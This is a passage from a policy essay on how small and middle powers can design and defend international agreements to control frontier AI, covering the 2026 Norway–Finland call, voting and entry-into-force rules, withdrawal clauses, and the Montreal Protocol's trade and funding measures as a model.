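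The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three requests. The leaders ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

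Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch. They represent 20 countries and the European Commission:

- from Europe: Norway, Finland (both its president and its prime minister), Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland, Spain, Moldova and the Commission
- from elsewhere: Australia, Canada, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya and South Africa

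Finnish President Stubb said that countries can compete, cooperate or withdraw in dealing with AI, and that cooperation is the right choice (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the initiative the same day (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026).

The United States, China, Britain and France are missing from the call's launch list. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) mentions no demand that anyone stay away, and other leaders can still sign, so the four countries' absence is not evidence of pressure. It also reports that the call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. Matthias Spielkamp of the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch criticised the call more sharply in cash.ch's *Staatschefs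 fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He said that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on, and that the EU and the American government could already hold developers liable under existing law. Governments could enforce existing law while negotiating a new institution, but he is right that enforcement could start sooner.

For a small country, the call is valuable mainly because it attracted signatories from both blocs. Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates all belong to the American-led Pax Silica, and Kazakhstan also belongs to the Chinese-led organisation, but none of them had to leave either group to sign. However, the leaders set no consequences for companies or absent powers that ignore them. The Netherlands has ASML, and the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's most advanced machines, but the statement doesn't mention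 using these assets, or access to the signatories' markets, as leverage.

### Why states pressed one at a time may not unite

If the signatories ever made such a threat, an outside power could respond by pressing them one at a time. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) explains why this can work even when the victims know they would be stronger together. The paper models attacks, with conquest as the main example, so applying it to treaties is an analogy.

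In the model, an attacker may want something from two states and moves against the more attractive one first. Only the attacker knows how much it wants from each. Resisting alone is worse for a state than surrendering, but resisting together is better. The second state sees the first attack and has to guess whether it is next. It helps the first state if it thinks the chance of that is above a threshold equal to the expected loss from fighting together divided by the loss from being conquered. If the first state expects no help, it surrenders.

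The table uses the paper's example values, which put the threshold at 60 per cent. It gives the cost of attacking one state as a share of the most the attacker could gain from it. When help and no help are both possible outcomes, the table assumes the one the attacker prefers.

| Cost of attacking one state | Chance that the second state is next if the first surrenders | What the second state does | Chance of a first attack |
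|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | Helps | 50% |
| 0.2 | 67% | Helps | 0% |
| 0.3 | 54% | Stays out | 91% |
| 0.6 | 25% | Stays out | 64% |

A higher cost of attacking at first discourages attacks, but above 0.25 the chance of an attack jumps. When the cost is high, the second state assumes that the attacker had a special reason to attack the first, so it feels safer and stays out. The attacker can then expect the first state to surrender. If the two states could rely on each other, there would be no attacks at a cost of 0.3.

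Suppose that Washington told Kazakhstan to leave WAICO or lose its chip licences. Indonesia would have to work out whether Washington objected to Kazakhstan's double membership or to anyone's membership of WAICO. If the demand came privately, with a reason that applied only to Kazakhstan, Indonesia could easily conclude that it was safe. A public demand to 35 governments at once, like the one in the leaked State Department draft, would leave Indonesia in much less doubt. An outside power that wants to avoid joint resistance should therefore keep its demands private and specific, and a threatened state should tell the others what it has heard.

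Che and colleagues find that separate assurances can make matters worse. If the attacker promises not to touch the second state, that state feels safer and has something to lose by helping, which exposes the first state. A guaranteed supply of chips to one treaty supporter could have the same effect. A promise between the potential victims to help each other has the opposite effect. With an attack cost of 0.3 and a loss of 10 from conquest, a penalty above about 0.6 for refusing to help would make the second state join the fight. In a coalition on AI, that penalty might be exclusion from a shared fund or computing centre.

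A state that expects good protection later may also be less willing to help other states now. An EU member that counts on the bloc to retaliate on its behalf has less reason to take risks for Kenya or Kazakhstan.

The analogy is weakest in the model's assumption that a state resisting alone does worse than one that surrenders. Several governments that refused American demands over the International Criminal Court alone lost military aid for a few years, then regained most of it. A state that supports a treaty may also gain when another supporter is punished, for instance if investment leaves the punished country for its own, so it may stay silent even when it understands the danger.

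### A proposal for an agreement among middle powers

In 2025 Alex Amadori and co-authors proposed a more ambitious kind of pooling. They want middle powers (countries with economic weight but no AI industry to match America's or China's) to make a binding agreement that prevents superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything.

Members of the agreement would first ban the most dangerous AI research at home and accept verification. They would then restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with non-members. As a non-member's research became more dangerous, members would move from tighter export controls to sanctions and then to economic isolation. In an extreme case, they would treat an attempt to build superintelligence as comparable to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. The agreement could start without the superpowers. Each new member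 would close another market to non-members, and in time a superpower might prefer joining to continuing a race it could lose.

The plan assumes that the members together control enough supplies, customers and investment to make isolation hurt the United States or China more than it hurts the members. It best meets the first of the three conditions for leverage, because ASML's machines, Zeiss's mirrors, Japanese chemicals, South Korean memory and Taiwanese factories are very hard to replace within a few years. But an embargo would mainly stop the supply of new chips, and the large stock already in American and Chinese data centres would keep running.

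The stronger objection is that middle powers depend on the countries they would sanction. Digital Watch reports that in June 2026 an American directive required Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To comply, the company removed both models for every customer. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, called it a "good thing" that American officials had recognised the danger of such models but criticised the move as "strictly nationalist", according to Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*. The directive showed that Washington can cut off foreign users of a leading model at very short notice, although it had nothing to do with a treaty. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Business Standard that even Britain and Germany depend for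 advanced AI on "the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing".

Losing the newest models would matter less to a coalition that wants to stop the development of even newer ones, and members could keep running open models they had already downloaded. Losing chips, cloud services and American military protection would hurt them much more. The plan most needs South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, which hold some of the best supply-chain assets, but they are among the countries least able to join early because they rely most directly on American protection.

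A memo described by Uppsala University (2026) suggests that mid-sized economies first reduce their dependence by pooling computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive frontier models of their own. Otherwise, they would have to either depend on whoever controls foreign systems or limit their use of AI and risk falling behind permanently. Pooling would strengthen their position in any later negotiation, but it would also add another developer to the race, which conflicts with the aim of Amadori's plan. It could serve both aims only if the members committed in advance to stop at the same limits they wanted others to accept.

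Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, relies less on leverage. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) starts from the premise that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If the superpowers came to believe this about the systems they are building, middle powers would need persuasion and a workable treaty text more than sanctions. Otherwise, middle powers would have to rely mainly on the threat of sanctions, and it is doubtful that they could keep it up for long. The plan therefore looks more useful as preparation for a time when Washington or Beijing already has doubts than as a way to force either to stop.

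### A checklist for a small foreign ministry

1. List exposures before the talks begin. For each large power, the ministry should write down what it could withdraw: export licences, models that run on foreign servers, aid, visas, port access, military help. Next to each item it should note the legal basis for withdrawing it, how long the country could manage without it, and who else could supply it. A second list should cover the country's own assets, judged by the same three conditions as Kazakhstan's and the Netherlands'.

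2. Find partners before declaring a position. Støre was already talking to colleagues abroad in the days before his call appeared, so no government had to sign alone. The best partners face the same penalty or own an asset that makes the first country's stronger. They should agree what each will do if an outside power threatens only one of them, because afterwards the others will be tempted to see it as a special case.

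3. Ask for compensation early. Some developing countries told Dialogue Earth that they supported cleaner shipping but had no assurance that the money raised would pay for a fair transition. By the week of the vote there was little time left to settle this, and the uncertainty gave them a reason to want a delay. A government that will need help with costs should name an amount and a method of payment while the text is still open, when its support is still worth something to the others.

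4. Put demands on record. After a threatening call or meeting, the official should write down the same day who said what, which decision it concerned and what penalty the caller named. The ministry can then ask the other government to confirm its position in writing. Some officials will withdraw a threat at that point, and a reply that repeats it is evidence. If publishing the note would be too dangerous, the ministry can give a dated copy to a partner government, which also warns the partner that it may get the next call.

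## Choosing rules for voting, entry into force and withdrawal

Procedural rules affect how well a threatened government can hold out. Drafters settle these rules early, often before anyone has applied pressure. The rules determine how many states an outside power has to win over and whether it can check that those states did what it asked. Most rules that make pressure harder also have a drawback, usually that some important states refuse to join.

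### Consensus or majority voting

Drafters first choose a forum, whose decision rule determines how many objections will block a text. The table is based on a hypothetical conference in which 120 states vote yes or no.

| Rule for adopting the text | "No" votes that stop it |
|---|---|
| Consensus | 1 |
| Three-quarters majority | 31 |
| Two-thirds majority | 41 |
| Simple majority | 60 |

Under consensus, an outside power with a seat at the talks can object by itself, as Russia did over autonomous weapons, and one without a seat needs only one member to object for it. Under a two-thirds rule, it has to win over 41 states to block a decision. Dal Bó's model of vote buying suggests that each vote may cost little to buy, but the outside power has to approach dozens of governments, and any of them may tell a reporter about it.

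A majority rule for adopting a text protects it only if procedural motions need the same majority. Adopting the shipping framework in October 2025 required two-thirds of the votes, but a simple majority was enough to adjourn for a year, so governments could stop the framework without voting against it. If adjourning had also required two-thirds, the motion would have needed 71 of the 106 votes cast, 14 more than it got.

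Supporters can also negotiate by consensus and, if that fails, put the text to a vote in another body. In August 1996 India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September by 158 votes to 3. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference, and the Assembly adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3. The large powers had helped to write both texts, and the objectors delayed adoption by only a few days or weeks. But a vote in the Assembly does not oblige any state to join, and India has never signed the test ban.

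### Treaties made outside the consensus forum

Governments that wanted to ban landmines gave up on consensus before they drafted their treaty. In May 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could agree only to restrict the mines. That October Canada invited willing governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a full ban. At the final talks in Oslo a two-thirds majority could adopt the text, so the other governments could refuse the United States' requests for an exception for Korea and a long delay. The treaty took effect in March 1999.

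The ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, has a similar history. In 2006 the convention's parties failed to agree to open negotiations. Norway then started separate talks, and 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008.

The United States, Russia, China and India have joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. Even so, members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that the treaty has 162 parties and that 15 states outside it now make such mines or keep the option to do so. More than 50 countries once made them. By the end of 2023, members of the cluster munitions treaty had destroyed all their declared stocks, nearly 1.5 million weapons.

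Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants also fell, from over 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 a year in the early 2010s. They have risen since, to at least 6,929 in 2025. Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined the landmine treaty, had the most, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Afghanistan had the most of any member, with almost 500. These figures fit the view that the treaty works where governments accept it, although governments at war are also the least likely to give up mines.

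In 2025 and 2026 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland became the first states to leave the landmine treaty. They feared Russia, and no outside power is known to have demanded that they withdraw, so their withdrawals look like free choices. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines. That is about 130 times the 115,000 that clearance teams destroyed worldwide in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

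These withdrawals point to the main drawback of leaving the consensus forum. A majority can write a strong treaty without the largest military powers, and the treaty can change what weapons most countries own. But it does little to reassure a member whose neighbor has a large army and hasn't joined.

### Open or secret ballots

An outside power that pays or threatens a state over its vote needs to know how the state voted. In a secret ballot, the state can accept the money, vote as it likes and deny having broken the bargain. The outside power could still pay based on the overall result, but Dal Bó calculated that this would cost much more.

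A secret ballot only partly protects states from outside pressure. If nobody votes yes, everyone knows how everyone voted. An outside power can also ask a delegation to photograph its ballot paper or to stay away, since absence is visible. Ratification is always public, so an outside power that cannot check a state's vote can threaten it over ratification instead.

The International Whaling Commission has rejected secret ballots several times. Japan proposed them at the 2004 meeting in Italy, arguing that small nations could then vote without fear of economic or political pressure from foreign governments or anti-whaling groups, according to the Mail & Guardian. Opponents replied that under secret ballots, governments could condemn whaling in public while making private deals to allow it, The Irish Times reported in *Japan loses first round in battle to bring back whaling*. The proposal lost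 by 29 votes to 24.

The proposal for secret ballots lost again the next year in South Korea, by 30 to 27. The Irish Times' *Pro-whaling nations suffer early vote defeat* reported that Gambia, Togo and Nauru, which seemed to be on Japan's side, did not vote because they had not paid their dues or had not yet arrived. Their votes would have given Japan a tie. Denmark opposed secrecy despite generally supporting Japan, according to The New Zealand Herald. In 2006 the proposal lost by 33 to 30, with one abstention, according to Reuters' *Japan loses second key vote at global whaling group*.

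It seems odd that Japan, which critics accused of buying votes, asked for secret voting, since this would have stopped it from checking how its supporters voted. Perhaps it trusted them and thought they were more afraid of other donors, or of losing tourists. Or it may have wanted to help governments that favoured whaling for their own reasons. In either case, Japan would have lost some control over its own side, but its opponents would have lost more.

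Less was at stake than the close votes suggest, because lifting the whaling ban required a three-quarters majority (RTÉ, *IWC rules out secret vote on whale ban*) and Japan had won less than half the votes when it sought secret ballots.

The strongest argument against secret ballots is that citizens also need to know how their government voted. At the IMO in October 2025, Greece and Cyprus abstained, although the European Union normally votes as a bloc. Renewable Matter, an Italian environmental magazine, reports that the abstentions broke EU rules. In a secret ballot, neither their EU partners nor their voters would have found out. Researchers also need recorded votes. Without them, Dippel could not have compared whaling votes with aid, and nobody could tell whether a threatened state had changed its position.

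The UN General Assembly elects temporary members of the Security Council by secret ballot but can record votes on resolutions by country. An AI treaty could likewise use secret ballots to elect a chair or choose where to put an inspectorate. An open vote is probably better for adopting the treaty itself, because a secret ballot would hide a government's choice from its own parliament and protect the government from pressure only until ratification.

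### Tacit or explicit acceptance

Some treaties let members change technical rules without a new round of ratification. Under tacit acceptance, an amendment binds unless enough states object within a set time. Under explicit acceptance, it binds only after enough states accept it in writing.

Governments normally get at least ten months after adoption to object to an amendment to MARPOL's rules on air pollution. The amendment fails if a third of the parties object, or if objecting states hold at least half of the world's shipping tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the objection period ends. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), from BIMCO, a large shipping association, describes the resulting minimum of 16 months. Under explicit acceptance, two-thirds of the parties, with at least half of the tonnage, must accept in writing.

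Suppose a treaty has 108 parties, about as many as those air pollution rules have. To block an amendment, an outside power has to persuade 36 states to object formally under tacit acceptance, but needs 37 states to do nothing under explicit acceptance. Inaction is easier to secure because a state that does nothing does not have to explain itself, and many governments are slow with paperwork even when they support a rule. Between 1966 and 1973, governments adopted several sets of amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea, which required explicit acceptance, and none took effect.

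This explains why, in October 2025, the United States wanted to switch the shipping framework from tacit to explicit acceptance. Tacit acceptance could have brought the framework into force during 2027, before its first monitoring year was due to start in January 2028. Explicit acceptance would probably have taken much longer, and BIMCO could not rule out that some duties would apply retroactively.

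The IMO never voted on the change because it adjourned first. India and Kenya both defended tacit acceptance that week, according to Renewable Matter, but then voted for the delay. They evidently did not want a rule that would have kept the framework from ever taking effect.

The case for explicit acceptance was reasonable. BIMCO notes that most MARPOL amendments are small adjustments, whereas this one would have collected very large sums and required fuels that are still scarce and expensive. A government might fairly want its parliament's consent before accepting such a charge. The IMO's legal division had advised that MARPOL could be used for it if the parties agreed.

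Tacit acceptance therefore works best for details that follow from duties states have already ratified. In an AI treaty, drafters could use it to update safety tests or the computing power at which developers must report a training run. A ban on a whole class of systems should go through ratification. If drafters use tacit acceptance for major new duties, opponents can fairly complain that states did not consent to them, and members may leave the treaty rather than file an objection.

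### Entry thresholds

A new treaty usually needs ratifications before it takes effect, and the entry threshold determines whose refusal can stop it.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has one of the strictest thresholds. It names 44 states that had nuclear power or research reactors and took part in the negotiations, and all 44 must ratify. Nine have not done so or have taken their ratification back:

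- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified.
- India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.
- Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed states ratify it. This rule protects members from having to stop testing while an important rival continues, but it also lets an outside power block the treaty by keeping any one of the 44 out. The treaty has not entered into force in thirty years, despite more than 170 ratifications. It has still had some influence. Its monitoring stations operate, and between the summer of 1998 and the end of 2025 North Korea was the only country to announce a nuclear test explosion.

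The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions, based its rule for entry into force on countries' shares of emissions instead of naming the countries that had to join. It needed 55 parties, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced 36.1 per cent. When President Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, the other industrialised countries still had 63.9 per cent, so the treaty could enter into force without the United States, but not if countries with more than 8.9 per cent also stayed out. Russia, with 17.4 per cent, could therefore block it alone. Japan, with 8.5 per cent, fell just short of being able to.

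Russia used its position to win concessions. In 2001 negotiators nearly doubled the amount it could claim for carbon stored in its managed forests, from about 17 to 33 million tonnes a year. In May 2004 the EU agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said that the EU's flexibility would help Russia's attitude to Kyoto. Russia ratified the protocol that November, and it took effect in February 2005. The EU also wanted Russia in the WTO for other reasons, so it gave up fairly little by offering this side payment.

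Using 1990 as the base year also helped Russia. Its emissions had fallen by about a third after the Soviet economy collapsed, so part of its bargaining power came from the emissions of factories that had since closed.

To take effect, the Paris Agreement of 2015 also required 55 parties with 55 per cent of emissions, but it counted global emissions. China had the largest share, about 20 per cent, so no single country could block it. Paris took effect in less than a year, compared with more than seven for Kyoto, although it also helped that China and the United States wanted to join and that each country could set its own target.

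The nuclear ban treaty needed only 50 ratifications, from any states, to enter into force. Since 122 states had voted to adopt it, an outside power would have had to keep at least 73 of them out to block it. When the treaty was three ratifications short, the United States tried to persuade governments to withdraw, but failed. However, no state with nuclear weapons has joined, so the treaty has not eliminated any warheads.

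If a treaty takes effect after a set number of ratifications, pressure on a state to stay out is most useful when one more ratification would reach that number. Supporters can avoid exposing a single government to this pressure by having several states deposit their ratifications on the same day. If the treaty needs three more, five states can deposit theirs together, so that no single state decides whether it takes effect.

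### A threshold for an AI treaty

An AI treaty could use computing power the way Kyoto used emissions. *Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, leaving about 18 per cent for all other countries.

A state can block a share threshold alone if its share is larger than 100 per cent minus the threshold. With 72 per cent, the United States can block any threshold above 28 per cent. If it stays out, China becomes pivotal for any threshold between 18 and 28 per cent, much as Russia did for Kyoto. Each treaty in the table needs at least 50 ratifications, and the rows differ in their other requirements.

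| Further requirement | Can it take effect without the United States? | Without the United States and China? | Smallest share of computing power it would bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Close to 0% |
| 15% of computing power | Yes | Yes, if most other holders join | 15% |
| 25% | Yes, if China joins | No | 25% |
| 55% | No | No | 72% |
| Both the United States and China by name | No | No | 82% |

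If a treaty could take effect only once countries with 55 per cent of the world's computing power had joined, a threshold borrowed from Kyoto, the United States could block it by staying out, without threatening anyone. If it required 50 countries to join, regardless of their computing power, the United States would have to press many governments to stay out. However, even if every country except the United States and China joined, the treaty would cover only 18 per cent of computing power. A 15 per cent threshold would ensure that the treaty binds at least some important holders, but it would make a few countries with large data centres the obvious targets for pressure.

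The result also depends on whether drafters count chips by location or by owner. Epoch's figures of 72 per cent for America and 10 per cent for China describe where chips ended up. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, while five American companies owned 71 per cent. Counting by ownership would roughly halve China's share and leave America's veto in place. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that about a fifth of the computing power available to China in November 2026 came from data centres abroad that its companies accessed remotely. A threshold based on location would count some of that power towards Malaysia or another host country, even though a Chinese laboratory was using it.

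Shares also change quickly. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch's figures, puts the American share of new computing power at 60 to 63 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. Drafters could attach a fixed table of shares to the treaty, as Kyoto's did. This would prevent later arguments over data, but the table would soon be out of date. If they updated the shares instead, a country could gain or lose a veto while others were still ratifying. With a 55 per cent threshold, the United States would have a veto whichever of these years was used, since even 60 per cent is well above the 45 per cent needed to block.

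A better design might divide the treaty into two stages. Light duties, such as reporting serious incidents and sharing safety tests, could start after 20 ratifications. The more burdensome limits on frontier AI would start only once states with, say, 80 per cent of computing power had joined. A small state could then ratify early without limiting itself while the leading powers kept developing AI without limits. The United States could still stop the limits from taking effect, but it could not stop the creation of the institution that would later run them. But members might spend years running a reporting system with no limits to enforce, and the large powers could cite it as evidence that the world already had an AI treaty.

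### Reservations

A reservation is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change the legal effect of some provisions for itself. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows reservations unless the treaty bans them or they are incompatible with its object and purpose. The landmine, cluster munitions and nuclear ban treaties, the Kyoto Protocol and the Rome Statute all prohibit them.

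If a treaty bans reservations, an outside power cannot tell an ally to join but exempt, for example, the ally's American-run data centres, because the ally must accept the whole treaty or none of it. A government can also use the ban as an excuse for refusing such a request. But a state that objects to a single clause may stay out altogether, and some states get nearly the same effect as a reservation by declaring how they read a clause.

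States can also use side agreements to get around a ban on reservations. The Rome Statute bans reservations, so the United States could not ask members to use them to exempt Americans, and it asked for separate Article 98 agreements instead. Drafters who want to prevent this need a further clause that forbids members from making side agreements that conflict with their treaty duties. They should also avoid wording that seems to protect such agreements, as Article 98 arguably did.

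### The duty after signing

Months or years can pass between signature and entry into force, and an outside power can use that time to press states to stay out. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention offers some protection by forbidding signatories to defeat a treaty's object and purpose. States that have ratified have the same duty until the treaty takes effect, provided that its entry into force is not unduly delayed.

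The duty forbids acts that would make later compliance pointless, but it does not require a signatory to follow the treaty before it enters into force. A signatory of a treaty limiting frontier AI could probably keep training ordinary models, but a rushed training run far above the planned limit would be hard to defend. If an outside power asked the signatory to host such a run, it could reply that it had a legal duty to refuse.

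A signatory can end the duty by sending a letter saying that it does not intend to become a party. The Clinton administration signed the Rome Statute in December 2000. On 6 May 2002 the Bush administration told the UN Secretary-General that the United States did not intend to become a party, and within months it was asking other governments for Article 98 agreements. Running that campaign as a signatory would have been awkward. The letter also made the American position public, which quietly failing to ratify would not have done.

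A high threshold for entry into force weakens Article 18, which stops applying if entry into force is unduly delayed. The nuclear test ban has gone thirty years without taking effect, so a state that ratified it could argue that Article 18 no longer binds it. Drafters can limit this problem with a fallback, such as a lower threshold that applies if the treaty has not taken effect within five years.

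### Withdrawal and notice

Most treaties let members leave after a notice period. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a July 2026 paper by Lennart Finke, surveys exit clauses in older agreements. The table lists several of his cases and adds the landmine treaty.

| Treaty | Notice | Use of the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months, for extraordinary events | North Korea, 1993 and 2003 |
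| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months, for extraordinary events | United States, out in 2002 |
| Landmine treaty | 6 months, or longer during a war | Five European states, 2025–26 |
| Nuclear ban treaty | 12 months, or longer during a war | None |
| Paris Agreement | 1 year, after an initial 3 years | United States, twice |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | Japan, 1934 |

Requiring notice before withdrawal makes it harder for an outside power to pressure a member into leaving. The outside power has to keep its threat believable until the withdrawal takes effect, and the treaty's supporters can use that time to make a counteroffer. A new government in the member state may also reverse the decision. But a long notice period deters some states from joining, and a member that urgently wants to leave may break the treaty instead of waiting.

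A rule against withdrawal can keep a state legally bound to a treaty without making it comply. Ukraine could not leave the landmine treaty during its war with Russia, so in July 2025 it announced that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty. Human Rights Watch considers the suspension unlawful and reports that Ukraine has since made and used new mines.

In 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. Drafters can prevent this by stating that a state that suspends its withdrawal must begin a new notice period if it later decides to leave.

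Many arms control treaties also require a departing state to name extraordinary events, related to the treaty's subject, that endanger its supreme interests. A government leaving an AI treaty because of a tariff threat would struggle to do this honestly, since tariffs are unrelated to AI safety. It would have to invent a reason or reveal the threat. This requirement would be more useful if the state also had to answer questions from the other members during the notice period.

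### Ending a limit on frontier AI

Finke asks how states should relax or end an agreement that caps the computing power used to train an AI system. He assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, and that a few states outside the agreement have a smaller but real ability to build frontier AI. His agreement would last five years. At the start, members would set up an organisation to propose conditions for raising the cap. These conditions would have to address AI systems acting outside human control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If members could not agree on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

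Members could also withdraw individually on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke bases the notice period on how quickly a state outside the agreement could build a data centre once it had enough chips to catch up. The fastest completed construction of such a facility took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI.

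The reasoning is sensible for a member worried about an outsider, but it gives less weight to the members that remain after another withdraws. If a leading AI power gives notice, the others have four months to persuade it to stay or prepare for a race, but the fastest planned construction of a data centre on the largest scale would take 12 months. In a study of 86 agreements that Finke cites, about 70 per cent had a notice period longer than four months. A longer period would make it harder to pressure a member into withdrawing, though Finke is right that a government facing a sudden military threat might not wait for it to end.

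The five-year limit tells anyone who wants to apply pressure when to do it. Finke acknowledges that interested groups would try to influence the decision on renewal. His agreement would have 33 members, the 32 NATO countries and China. If all of them must agree to extend it, an outside power or a member that wants the cap to end needs only one government to refuse. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could decide instead, but most small states would then lose their say in the decision along with their veto. Drafters could also reverse the default, so that the cap continues unless two-thirds of the members vote to end it. Opponents would then need 22 governments instead of one, but some states would probably refuse to sign a cap that might never end.

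## Using trade rules, payments and shared benefits to hold members

A treaty can make membership worth more by paying members, giving them more time to comply, or restricting trade with countries that stay out. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, did all three, and every UN member has joined it. Rules on voting and withdrawal can slow an outside power down, but they do not add to the value of membership.

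### How the ozone treaty grew

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light. Two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it took effect on 1 January 1989. It first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments ended nearly all CFC production in rich countries by 1996 and in developing countries by 2010.

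A country outside the treaty would have benefited from the repaired ozone layer without paying for it, and its factories could have taken over the business that members gave up. Trade limits removed most of that advantage. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and stop selling to them in 1993. In 1993 they also began to ban imports from non-parties of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. They considered also banning imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with the chemicals, but decided that customs officers could not enforce such a ban.

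Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year got ten extra years to comply. This did not satisfy China and India, which wanted rich countries to pay for the change. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to set up a fund with $160 million for its first three years, and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund covers the extra cost of complying, such as converting a refrigerator factory. Rich and developing countries have seven seats each on its committee, and a contested decision needs a majority of both groups. The parties set the fund's budget for 2024 to 2026 at $965 million.

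The Montreal Protocol had about 30 parties when it took effect. By September 2009 it had 196, and it became the first UN environmental treaty that every UN member had ratified. It now has 198 parties.

The fund and the trade limits started within a few years of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The fund probably mattered more to China and India, which had large home markets and asked openly for money. Trade probably mattered more to South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators and joined in 1992, before the ban on products could apply to it. Members rarely had to apply the limits because so many of the countries that the limits would have hurt joined.

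The treaty also had several advantages that an AI agreement may lack. The United States, the largest producer and consumer of CFCs, wanted it. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would bring the country long-run benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. By the same estimate, the United States would have gained by cutting CFCs even if no other country did. Industry resisted at first, but DuPont, the largest producer, earned only about 2 per cent of its revenue from CFCs. In 1988 the company announced that it would stop making them, and it expected to sell the substitutes. The trade limits therefore only had to bring in countries that mattered less to the market than the existing members.

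### What a trade measure adds to the calculation

The three measures affect a state's decision to join in different ways. Extra time makes complying less of a burden, the fund increases side payments, and trade limits reduce the benefits of staying out.

Take again a state for which joining is worth 5 and staying out is worth 6. If members adopt a trade measure against non-parties that lowers the value of staying out to 4, the state joins. The outside power can reverse this only by adding more than 1 in expected value to its offer or threat. It could raise the promised reward from 6 to above 8, at the earlier odds of 50 per cent, or raise the threatened penalty from 10 to more than 13.3, if the state still saw a 30 per cent chance of suffering it.

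The treaty has an advantage over an outside power that rewards states for staying out. The outside power has to reward each state it keeps out, while the treaty's trade measure costs members nothing once every state has joined. Until then, members also lose trade with the countries they exclude.

The figure of 2 also depends on how many countries apply the measure. Suppose a non-party loses 2 when the whole world market is closed to it, and proportionally less when only part of the market is. If members hold half the market, the non-party loses 1, which makes joining and staying out equally good for it. If they hold more than half, it joins, which adds its market to theirs and increases the loss for the next state that stays out. If they hold less than half, it stays out, and a treaty that starts too small may never grow. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem because it could not take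 effect without countries that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption.

### Three proposals for AI

Three proposals would use similar incentives for AI. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify whether states regulate AI properly. Members would limit trade with states that fail. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe proposes that the United States and its allies share the benefits of AI with states that accept safety rules and deny the necessary chips to the rest. The strictest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival.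 The paper contains a full draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt.

| | Trager and colleagues | O'Keefe | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
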